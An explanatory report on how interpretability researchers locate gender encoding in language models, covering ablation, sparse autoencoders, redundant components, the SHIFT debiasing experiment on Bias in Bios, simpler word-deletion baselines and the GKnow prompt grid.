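# How the choice of components and the labelling of features affect claims about where a model encodes gender

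## What it takes to say where a model encodes gender

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Many of its results are claims about where a language model encodes a concept, such as in a certain layer or in a handful of its parts. Gender is a common test case because English marks it in a few short words that are easy to measure (*he*, *she*) and language models reproduce the stereotypes in their training text. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) traced gender bias in the smallest standard version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a small share of its parts. Intervening on 10 of its attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) makes a similar claim about machine translation, that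 removing a small set of attention heads often switches the translation to the masculine where the context calls for a feminine form.

To understand these claims, a reader needs to know what an attention head is, what removing one involves, and what else could have produced the same result.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current models are transformers, which start by replacing each token with a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any point, the list equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)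 points out that this additive design lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts.

Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Neurons, which sit in a block called the MLP, transform the information at one position at a time. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model predicts the next word at the position of *that*. To affect the prediction, anything it has computed from *nurse* has to move two words to the right, and only attention heads can move it.

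Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for directions in the space of activations (the numbers at some point in the network) and use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, to find them. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as

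x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one, which this report calls a feature (some papers use "latent"). fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the input x, and it is zero for most features on most inputs. The constant b is the same for every input. The error ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error held between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations. Even a small error could contain all of the gender information. If gender accounts for half a percent of the variance, for example, all of it would fit inside a 5% error. The error also contains information the model uses. When Marks and colleagues removed it from the residual stream while testing subject–verb agreement, the model's performance fell severely. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) divides the error into linear structure, which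 a better dictionary could have learned, and a nonlinear remainder, and finds that SAEs trained on broad text leave more linear structure in the error than SAEs trained on a single domain. Gender information in the error has no feature of its own, so nobody can inspect, name or remove it feature by feature.

Here, a component is a part of a model that a researcher can score or remove, including heads, neurons, features and the connections between them. A circuit is a set of components that, according to some analysis, together produce a behaviour.

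### Measuring the effect of one component

The usual way to test a component is to ablate it, that is, to overwrite its activation with some other value and see what changes. The size of the change is the component's indirect effect:

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here x is the input, m is a number computed from the model's output, and a is the component's activation. The expression do(a = a′) means that the researcher sets a to a′ and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

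Vig and colleagues report that after "The nurse said that", the model assigned *she* a probability of 22.4% and *he* 3.1%. After "The man said that", it assigned *she* 2.4% and *he* 31.5%. Let m be the log probability of *she* minus that of *he*. Then m is 1.98 for the nurse and −2.57 for the man, so replacing "nurse" with "man" changes m by −4.55.

To find how much of that shift passes through one attention head, a researcher runs the model on the sentence about the man, saves the head's activation, a′, and then runs the sentence about the nurse with a′ in place of the head's own value. Suppose that *she* falls to 15% and *he* rises to 6% (both figures are invented). Then m is 0.92, and the head's indirect effect is 0.92 − 1.98 = −1.06, a little under a quarter of the whole shift. Where no matching sentence exists, Marks and colleagues set a′ to zero. Because a model has far too many features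 to ablate one at a time, they estimate most indirect effects from gradients. These estimates are called attribution scores.

### Readable, used, and doing a particular job

"The model encodes gender in this component" can mean at least three things: that someone could work out the gender from the component's activation, that the model uses this gender information to produce its output, or that the component does a specific job with gender, such as detecting it in a noun or copying it to a later word. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that each claim needs its own evidence, and that researchers in both neuroscience and interpretability have repeatedly gone from one claim to the next without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale of six levels, from the presence of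 a feature to an explanation of the network's computation.

Evidence that gender is readable usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. People tend to infer too much from a successful probe. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If a probe predicts refusal from some layer, refusal is decodable from that layer. They argue that this is not enough to show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, since an earlier layer could hold some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusals.

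Van Koevering and Field (2026) report such a gap for gender in *It's How You Ask*. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and added an instruction to sign off with a given name, chosen from the most common men's and women's names in the 1990 US census. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, could tell women's names from men's with 71.7% accuracy at the fifth layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Yet the gender of the name had no significant effect on the length, vocabulary or readability of the responses. Requests with more hedges and tag questions, a style sociolinguists associate with women, did draw plainer responses, however, and probes could identify the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy.

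The authors conclude that the network encodes the gender of the name but does not route it to the output, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. The responses appear to come from GPT-4, while the probes read Llama, so the two halves of the finding probably describe different models. The authors did swap activations inside Llama, but only between the two styles of request, never between names. They also measured only style, and a model could ignore a name when choosing its vocabulary and still use it when choosing a pronoun. The study does show how easily a readable signal can coexist with a null result on the particular outputs measured.

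*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features a probe uses with those that affect the answer in a single model, though it studied truth rather than gender. It used a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranked SAE features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Ablating features that were on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that were only on the probe list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Most of the features aligned with the probe were therefore of little use in predicting what would change the model's answer.

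A large indirect effect shows that the model uses a component, at least on the prompts tested, but not what the component does. Vig and colleagues also used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", in which the pronoun could refer to either person. They looked at the three attention heads with the largest indirect effects. One attended to the person who fits the stereotype (the nurse), another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person (the farmer). All three heads mediate gender bias, but researchers can't tell from the scores alone that they do different things. Hu and colleagues advise researchers who want to establish a component's role to state the operation they think it performs, and then to predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

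### Two components in series and in parallel

Even the claim that the model uses gender at a certain place is harder to test than it looks from the formula, because the result depends on how the components connect. Suppose a model has two components, A and B, whose activations a and b are 1 when the subject of the sentence is female and 0 after ablation. Let m again measure how strongly the model prefers *she* to *he*, with m = 4 when both components are intact.

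In a series arrangement, A detects gender in the noun and B passes A's signal on to the output, so b = a and m = 4b. Ablating either component keeps the signal from reaching the output, so m drops to 0.

In a parallel arrangement, A and B each get gender from the noun independently, and the output, m = 4 × max(a, b), needs only one of them. Ablating either component leaves the other to supply the full signal. Each therefore has an indirect effect of zero, although together they carry all the gender information.

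| Arrangement | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series: m = 4b, b = a | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel, either is enough: m = 4 × max(a, b) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Parallel, contributions add: m = 2a + 2b | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one component at a time would report two locations for gender in the series model and none in the parallel one. The bottom row shows that the parallel model's components are missed because they are redundant. When the components' contributions add up instead, each removal causes a drop of 2, and the researcher would find both.

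The opposite experiment is to take a sentence with no female subject, where m is 0, and give A the value it has when the subject is female. In the redundant model this raises m to 4, and so does the same change to B, so each component now looks like the only location of gender. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the two experiments measure quantities that are generally unrelated. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the smallest circuit that best reproduces a behaviour includes only one connection from each redundant set. Such a circuit can match the full model and still omit half of the places where gender is encoded.

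Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher ablates another head and then take over its function, usually only in part. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a head that contributed 4 would seem to contribute 1.2. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* may contain another case. Performance in TowerPlus, one of its translation models, declined gradually as more heads were removed, which the paper presents as a hint of more robust or diffuse encoding.

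Researchers can expose redundancy by removing components together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment that did this in mice, which had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant motor area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, activity did not recover before the delay ended, which showed that each side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

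But researchers must suspect the right pair of components before they can remove them together. The 144 heads of the small GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the SAEs of Marks and colleagues have 64 features for every dimension of the activation they decompose. Nobody tests all the combinations, so researchers have to choose which kind of component to examine, which ones to score, and which to remove together. The kind of component alone can change where the effect appears. Vig and colleagues found the effect mostly in the middle layers of GPT-2 when they examined attention heads, but strongest in the embedding and the first layer when they examined neurons with a different set of sentences.

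Researchers also have to label the components they select. An SAE gives each feature a direction and a list of activations, but no name. A label such as "female pronouns" comes from a person or language model that has looked at some of the text on which the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues note that a label can predict this activity well without confirming what the feature does in the model. A claim that a model encodes gender in a given set of features therefore depends on both which components are selected and how they are labelled.

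## A worked case: removing gender from a classifier of biographies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* describes an experiment that involves both choices. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then searched for the features behind its decisions, inspected them by hand, and ablated the ones that looked irrelevant to a person's profession. After this procedure, which they named SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), the classifier almost stopped relying on gender. Other researchers have repeated the experiment with features from different parts of the same model. Their results show how much the apparent location of gender depends on what a researcher removes.

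### The classifier and its training data

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset of short professional biographies, each labelled with a profession and a gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

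A classifier trained on the ambiguous set can get every answer right by detecting profession, gender, or a mix of the two. Marks and colleagues wanted this worst case because nearly all earlier methods for removing an unwanted signal need some examples in which the signal would give the wrong answer. They kept the balanced set for testing.

They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. They ran each biography through the model, took the residual stream after the fifth layer (layer 4, because the numbering starts at 0), averaged it over all the tokens, and trained a linear head on the average. The language model itself stayed as it was. The head computes

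score = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T + c

Here xₜ is the residual stream at token t, T is the number of tokens, and w and c are the head's learned parameters. A high score means nurse and a low score means professor. Each *she* in a biography affects the score directly through its embedding, which is still part of the residual stream at layer 4, and indirectly through what the layers in between compute from it.

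Marks and colleagues picked layer 4 because heads trained there were the most accurate on held-out ambiguous data. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that heads trained on the last layer did no better than guessing, for reasons they could not work out.

### From half a million features to 55

To list candidate features, Marks and colleagues took m to be the classifier's loss, the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct profession. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change m on the ambiguous set, using the average gradient at ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero. They summed the effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged over biographies, and kept every feature whose effect was larger than 0.1. Their SAEs cover the embedding and the attention, MLP and residual stream of each layer up to the head. Of the roughly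 half a million features in these SAEs, 67 passed the threshold.

This score cannot separate gender from profession. The two always occur together in the ambiguous set, so a feature for *she* and a feature for *nurse* both help to lower the loss. A person has to tell them apart. The researchers looked up each of the 67 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the passages where an SAE feature is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. They ablated one feature, in the attention output of layer 3, that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as *husband* and *née*. They kept another, in the residual stream of layer 2, that was active on *RN* and *nurse*. Many of the rest responded to gendered pronouns or names, and only a few to nursing, science or academia. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and kept 12.

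The people judging the features asked whether each one was relevant to profession, not whether it was about gender. A feature that responded to neither would also have been among the 55, so the list may include features unrelated to gender. The judges had also designed the training set and knew which signal was unwanted, whereas SHIFT is meant for cases in which nobody knows this beforehand.

The last steps were to set the 55 features to zero and, optionally, retrain the head on the ambiguous set with the features still at zero.

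### The results

Marks and colleagues ran the experiment on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google, and compared SHIFT with several alternatives:

- Concept bottleneck probing replaces a biography's activations with their similarity to 20 keywords about the two professions, such as *hospital* and *tenure*, and trains a head on those similarities.
- The random row ablates the same number of randomly selected SAE features.
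- The feature skyline uses the balanced set to find the features in the circuit that contribute most to gender accuracy, and ablates as many of them as SHIFT does.
- The neuron skyline does the same with neurons.
- The oracle is a head trained on the balanced set.

All figures are percentages on balanced data. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender when "professor" is counted as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50.

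| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
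| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, the original classifier was mostly a gender classifier. SHIFT brought gender accuracy close to 50% and raised profession accuracy by 27 points. Retraining raised profession accuracy by another five points. On their project page, Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT performs as well as training on balanced data. This is true of average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group is still about three points lower than with balanced training.

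The result from the retrained head is more informative, because the head learned from the ambiguous set, in which gender still predicted every label, yet did not go back to using gender. Gender must therefore have become harder to read from the averaged activations than profession. Some gender information may still remain, since a head can ignore one of two equally predictive signals if the other is easier to read. Measuring how much remained would require training a separate probe to predict gender from the ablated activations.

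The table contains more information than it seems to, because the accuracies are connected. Call male professors and female nurses the matched groups, since their combinations occur in training, and male nurses and female professors the crossed groups. On a matched biography, any answer is right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. On a crossed biography, it is right about exactly one. If c is the accuracy on the matched groups and k is the profession accuracy on the crossed groups, then

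profession accuracy = (c + k) / 2

gender accuracy = (c + 100 − k) / 2

Subtracting the second from the first gives k = 50 + profession accuracy − gender accuracy. For the original Pythia classifier, k is 24.5%, so it followed gender in about three out of four crossed cases. For SHIFT, k is 84.5%, or 91.1% with retraining.

The same arithmetic shows that worst-group accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much gender information is left, because a low score can have two causes. In the original Pythia classifier, the worst group scored 24.4% and the crossed groups averaged 24.5%, so both crossed groups did about equally badly, as expected if the classifier relies on gender. With SHIFT on Gemma, before retraining, the worst group scored 50.0% and the crossed groups averaged 74.5%, so the other crossed group scored about 99%. Reliance on gender would have lowered accuracy in both, so it is more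 likely that the ablation moved all the scores in one direction and the head, still using its old threshold, assigned too many people to one profession. After retraining, which sets a new threshold, the worst group scored 92.9%.

### How much the inspection contributed

SHIFT removed 55 of 67 candidate features (82%) on Pythia and 43 of 46 (93%) on Gemma. Since so few candidates were kept, the obvious comparison is to remove all of them, but Marks and colleagues do not report this for either model. If ablating all 67 features on Pythia and retraining the head had worked equally well, the labels would have added nothing beyond the scores used to select the candidates. This could well happen, because a retrained head can use any profession information left in the activations, including information in the many features that fell below the threshold.

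The random row does not test the labels. Marks and colleagues do not say where the random features came from, but they are very unlikely to have come from the 67 candidates. Any 55 of those candidates must include at least 43 of the features that SHIFT removed, because only 12 others are available. Removing that many would almost certainly have changed the classifier, and the random ablation changed nothing. The random features probably came from the whole dictionary, where most features are inactive most of the time. In the attention SAEs, for example, only 12 to 20% of the features were active even once in a sample of 512 tokens. The row confirms that the scores identify features that matter to this head, but testing the labels would require ablating random subsets of the candidates.

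The feature skyline comes closer to such a test, because it chooses from the same circuit. Marks and colleagues conclude from it that SHIFT identifies the best features to remove, or nearly the best. But the skyline also removes 55 of the 67, so the two sets share at least 43 features however the features were labelled, and their results should be similar. The skyline's reported worst-group accuracy on Pythia, 62.9%, is also doubtful. If the four groups are equally large, its profession and gender accuracies imply that the crossed groups average 84.2%, so no group could score below 68.4%. Either the reported figure comes from a different sample or one of the numbers is wrong. SHIFT's apparent lead of 13 points over the skyline is therefore weak evidence that human judgement beat a selection that used the balanced set. On Gemma, where the two sets can differ by at most three features, the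 skyline was ahead by almost seven points.

### Removing gender from different places

The 55 features are spread over the embedding and the layers above it, which might suggest that gender is encoded throughout the model. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested how much of the effect depends on each part. They turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs by replacing the human judge with a language model. In one comparison on Pythia-70M, they restricted the ablation to certain parts of the model. "Standard" SAEs are the type Marks and colleagues used, and TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each token.

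| Where gender-related features were ablated | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4, standard SAEs | 88% |
| Embedding only, standard SAE | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only, standard SAEs | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only, standard SAEs | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only, standard SAEs | 79% |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, one TopK SAE | 90% |

A researcher who had tried only the embedding could have reported that the classifier's gender information is there, since ablating it there has nearly the full effect. Someone who had tried only layers 0 to 4 could have said the same about those layers, and someone who had used a single TopK SAE could have named layer 4.

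The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* splits the original 55 features in the same way, into ten that belong to the embedding and 45 that don't. Ablating all 55 gave a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 76%. Ablating only the ten embedding features gave 85.6% and 72.3%, and ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

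The gains do not add up, and the size of the mismatch is informative. Karvonen and colleagues measure success as the share of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle that an ablation closes:

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

The original classifier's accuracy is 61.9% and the oracle's is 93.0%. Ablating all 55 features closes 86% of that gap, ablating only the ten embedding features closes 76%, and ablating only the other 45 closes 71%. If each group removed a separate part of the gender signal, the last two shares should add up to 86%, but they add up to 147%. Some of the excess arises because weakening the gender signal further hardly changes accuracy once that signal is weaker than the profession signal, so even separate contributions would add up to slightly more than 86%. But most of what the two ablations remove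 appears to be the same information at two points on its way to the head, as in the series arrangement, where cutting either component stops the signal.

The model's architecture makes ablating gender likely to succeed at both the embeddings and the residual stream after layer 4. Everything the model computes about a biography starts from its token embeddings, so zeroing the embedding features for *she* and *her* also changes every later feature that depends on those words. The head reads only the residual stream after layer 4, so removing gender there has the same effect on the head wherever the gender information came from. Successful ablation at either point may therefore show nothing about what happens in between.

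The post's worst-group figures differ by 14 points, while the profession accuracies differ by less than two. This might mean that the embedding matters more. It might also be because the 45 later features include features of the residual stream itself, and removing them may shift the head's scores as described above for Gemma. The post does not give the gender accuracies, which would show whether removing the larger set left more gender information behind or only a badly placed threshold.

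The results also depend on the dictionary. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, ablating residual-stream features in the same language model reached 79% with standard SAEs at layers 3 and 4, but 90% with one TopK SAE at layer 4. The residual stream at these layers seems to contain only part of the removable gender signal when judged by the standard SAEs, but layer 4 alone seems to contain nearly all of it when judged by the TopK SAE. This is most likely because the TopK SAE separated gender from profession more cleanly, so ablation could remove more of the gender signal without damaging the rest.

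*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found something similar when it repeated SHIFT with specialised SAEs, which aim to capture rarer concepts than general SAEs do. The specialised SAEs increased worst-group accuracy by 12.5% and lowered gender accuracy compared with the general ones. Their additional features accounted for some of what the general SAEs had left in the error term.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, chose the features with a method called CircuitLasso. It fits a lasso regression, a linear model that pushes most of its weights to zero, to predict the label from the SAE features of one layer, without ablating anything during the search. The researchers then went through the features with the largest weights, identified by hand those that correlated with gender, and zeroed them. On Pythia-70M, with 41 features selected,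 profession accuracy was 90.5%, gender accuracy 50.1% and worst-group accuracy 75.8% before retraining, and 94.2%, 50.6% and 88.7% after it. These figures are all close to what SHIFT achieved with 55 features from across the model.

Yin and colleagues present this as a demonstration that their features are useful, and do not claim to have found a multi-layer circuit. Their comparison with SHIFT on Pythia needs some care because they probably took SHIFT's accuracies from Marks and colleagues and did not run it again. The accuracies in the two papers match to the decimal, although Yin and colleagues give SHIFT's number of features as 49. On Gemma-2-2B, their SHIFT figures differ from the earlier ones. They report a worst-group accuracy of 43.7% before retraining and 92.4% afterwards, compared with 50.0% and 92.9% in Marks and colleagues.

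### Deleting the words instead

If a few embedding features are nearly enough, a researcher may not need features at all. The Alignment Forum post tests the simplest alternative, which is to remove pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and train a head on the ambiguous set in the usual way. Using the averaged activations of layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this head reached a profession accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

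The choice of layer matters too. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had placed their head, word deletion gave only 86.5%, better than the original classifier but clearly worse than SHIFT with retraining. The post does not explain the drop. First names and words like *husband* were not deleted, and by layer 4 the model may have turned more of them into a general signal for gender. Profession may also be easier to read at layer 1.

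For another language model, the post reports that no layers were necessary. A head trained on the averaged embeddings of the ambiguous biographies, with the gendered words removed, reached 92.7%. The oracle for the same embeddings reached 89%, although the post notes that this ordering came from one random seed. Averaged embeddings contain no information about word order or context, so a head trained on them is little more than a weighted count of words. The result suggests that telling professors from nurses in this dataset depends mostly on vocabulary. The post reports that the same method worked less well with Pythia's embeddings.

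The post objects to the dataset as a test, because an SAE could pass it even if its features recognised only specific words. It does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. This leaves two separate questions, whether SHIFT works and whether it beats simpler methods.

On the first question, the original result holds. SHIFT removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Word deletion does not need such examples either, but it requires someone to know that gender is the problem and to list the words that express it. SHIFT could in principle reveal an unwanted signal that nobody had thought of. Bias in Bios cannot properly test this advantage, because anyone who reads a few biographies from the ambiguous set will notice that all the professors are men.

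The results on this dataset show no clear advantage for SHIFT. At its better layer, word deletion does as well as SHIFT and takes far less work. Even concept bottleneck probing, which requires no SAEs, had much higher worst-group accuracy on Gemma than SHIFT without retraining, and came within about six points of SHIFT with retraining.

A fair test of SHIFT against word deletion would need an unwanted signal that no list of words can capture. The post suggests reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The task there would be to separate correct answers from answers that merely please the user, and both can use the same vocabulary. Karvonen and colleagues had already taken a step in this direction with Amazon reviews, where the two signals are the type of product and whether the review is positive. SHIFT separated SAEs of different quality on this data as well.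 People express approval in many more ways than they express gender, so a deletion list would be harder to write, but Karvonen and colleagues did not try one. In June 2026, Yin and colleagues returned to Bias in Bios with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They compared their method with concept bottleneck probing and with a probe on a small number of SAE features, but not with word deletion. Whether SHIFT does better than deletion on signals that are hard to capture with a word list remains open.

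### A classifier that prefers profession

In every case so far, the original classifier has relied more on gender than on profession, but whether it does depends on the model and on how the head was trained. The table gives the accuracies, before any ablation, of heads trained on male professors and female nurses and tested on balanced data.

| Language model | Source | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
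| Pythia-70M | Marks and colleagues | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-70M | Karvonen and colleagues | 72% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Marks and colleagues | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Karvonen and colleagues | 86% | 64% |

In each row, profession accuracy and gender accuracy add up to about 150%, because their sum in the formulas above is c + 50, and c is close to 100. A head trained on such data can therefore improve one accuracy only by lowering the other. On Gemma, the head trained by Karvonen and colleagues showed the opposite trade-off to the one trained by Marks and colleagues.

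Karvonen and colleagues report that heads on Pythia-70M mostly used gender, while heads on Gemma-2-2B mainly used profession. They do not explain the difference. Both signals fit the training labels perfectly, so a head probably relies on whichever is easier to extract. Any model can easily represent *he* and *she*. A small model may represent the concept of a professor only roughly, while in a larger model the many clues to a profession may add up to a stronger signal than the pronouns.

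The training settings can change the balance within one model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the head on Gemma with a large batch size, so that it processed many biographies before each weight update, gender accuracy fell below 55%, which means the head made little use of gender. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture, and they chose a batch size of 16. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the preference vary.

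The number of updates may explain the effect of batch size. Karvonen and colleagues trained on 4,000 texts for five passes, which makes 1,250 updates with batches of 16 but would make 40 with batches of 500. A head that receives few updates may learn only the strongest signal, while one that receives many can also learn to use the weaker one.

Marks and colleagues found that a wide range of layers in Gemma did equally well on the ambiguous data. To choose among them, they made an exception to their rule and looked at the balanced set. They chose layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst, because it left the most room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues used layer 19. The two teams' classifier heads also differed in learning rate and in the number of passes through the data, so these two results don't show which difference reversed the preference.

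For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task by removing profession so that the head would classify gender. The best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. On a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, gender accuracy rose from 69% to 94%. These figures are for whichever SAE performed best, so a typical SAE would do less well.

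If researchers try to locate gender by scoring features against a trained head that hardly uses gender, gender features get low scores and are left out of the candidates. Training the head in batches of 16 rather than 500 might change whether the resulting circuit contains gender, but it does not change Gemma's weights or how Gemma represents gender.

### Claims about location that survive

The best-supported claim is that most of the gender information used by the head on Pythia-70M was available from individual words. Two quite different interventions support this. One ablated ten embedding features without changing the text or the head, and the other deleted words from the text and trained a new head without editing the activations. The claim is limited to a task in which the head averages over all tokens and the biographies repeatedly use *he* or *she*.

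The experiment also shows that ablating the 55 features is enough to remove most of the head's reliance on gender. Ablating only ten of them, only the other 45, or a set chosen from a single layer is also enough. None of these sets can therefore be the one place where the model encodes gender, and the labels can't identify such a place because features with the same label occur at many points along the route.

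Ablating the embedding features also does not show that gender is encoded only in the embedding, because it removes both the words' direct contribution to the score and everything the later layers would have computed from them. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to ablate the embedding features while holding the later components at their original values, and then do the reverse. If the later layers combine a first name, a *née* and a mention of a husband into a general representation of a woman, the embedding ablation could not reveal it.

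Finally, all these scores measure the loss of a head that the researchers added. Pythia itself predicts the next token, and it may use other features to predict *he* or *she* after "The nurse said that". A feature that strongly affects the head's loss may therefore have no effect on that prediction.

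## Deciding what counts as gender and which examples to use

In the biographies, gender appeared mainly as *he* and *she*, and ablating ten embedding features nearly removed it. Researchers who start from other text may find other components, because English also expresses gender through first names, nouns such as *sister*, and associations with jobs and character traits. They have to decide which of these count as gender before the search begins, and in practice they do this by writing a list of example prompts.

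### What a pair of prompts varies

Many searches compare two prompts that are supposed to differ only in gender. How well a pair isolates gender depends on the kind of word that changes.

| Pair of prompts | Gender cue | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| "She identifies as" / "He identifies as" | pronoun | almost nothing |
| "Mary is nice, isn't" / "John is nice, isn't" | first name | whatever the model associates with each name |
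| "The sister is nice, isn't" / "The brother is nice, isn't" | kinship word | almost nothing |
| "The nurse is nice, isn't" / "The carpenter is nice, isn't" | occupation | workplace, training, tools |
| "The nurturing person is nice, isn't" / "The assertive person is nice, isn't" | adjective | temperament |

The pair determines what a search can find. A widely used method, EAP-IG, scores the connection from a component u to a later component v as

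score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × average of ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ is the activation of u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its activation on the altered prompt, and L measures the model's output. The method averages the gradient over a few points between the two prompts. If u has the same activation on both prompts, the first factor and the score are both zero. For example, a component that activates equally on all words for people would score zero with *sister* and *brother*, but might score high with *sister* and *table*.

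Pairs can also mix gender by definition with gender by stereotype. In the example from Vig and colleagues, replacing *nurse* with *man* changed the model's preference from *she* to *he*. *Man* is male by definition, while *nurse* is only associated with women. Replacing *nurse* with *carpenter* would have compared two stereotypes.

### A grid of gender tasks

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) builds its prompts around the distinction between factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning (*sister*, *king*), and stereotypical gender, which people merely associate with the word (*nurse*, *pilot*). Each prompt combines an assumption, the cue given to the model, with a prediction, the word it should produce. Either can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word such as *female*, a first name, a factually gendered noun or a stereotyped word. Excluding pairs of the same kind leaves 20 combinations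 and 91,490 prompts, of which the researchers used 6,992.

They concentrated on eight combinations:

| Assumption | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as [female] |
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | – |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
| Factually gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
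| Stereotyped word | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

In the other combinations, the expected word is too unlikely to study. After "Her name is", for instance, thousands of names are possible, and *Mary* gets well under 1% of the probability.

The word lists separate fact from stereotype less clearly than the definitions do. The stereotyped adjectives include *feminine* and *masculine* themselves, and *maid* is on the list of stereotyped occupations, while *milkmaid* and *maidservant* are on the factual list. The prompts probably also measure a general preference for *he*, because Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models tested, gives *he* an average probability of 55% after a stereotypically masculine subject but gives *she* only 15% after a stereotypically feminine one.

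### Do facts and stereotypes share a circuit?

For each of the eight tasks, Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they ablated everything else. They added connections in steps of 10,000, which is less than 1% of the total. They then measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the performance on one task remains when only another task's circuit is left. The table gives some results for Llama and Olmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

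| Circuit found with | Tested on | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| sister → *she* | nurse → *she* | 75% | 91% |
| nurse → *she* | sister → *she* | 87% | 98% |
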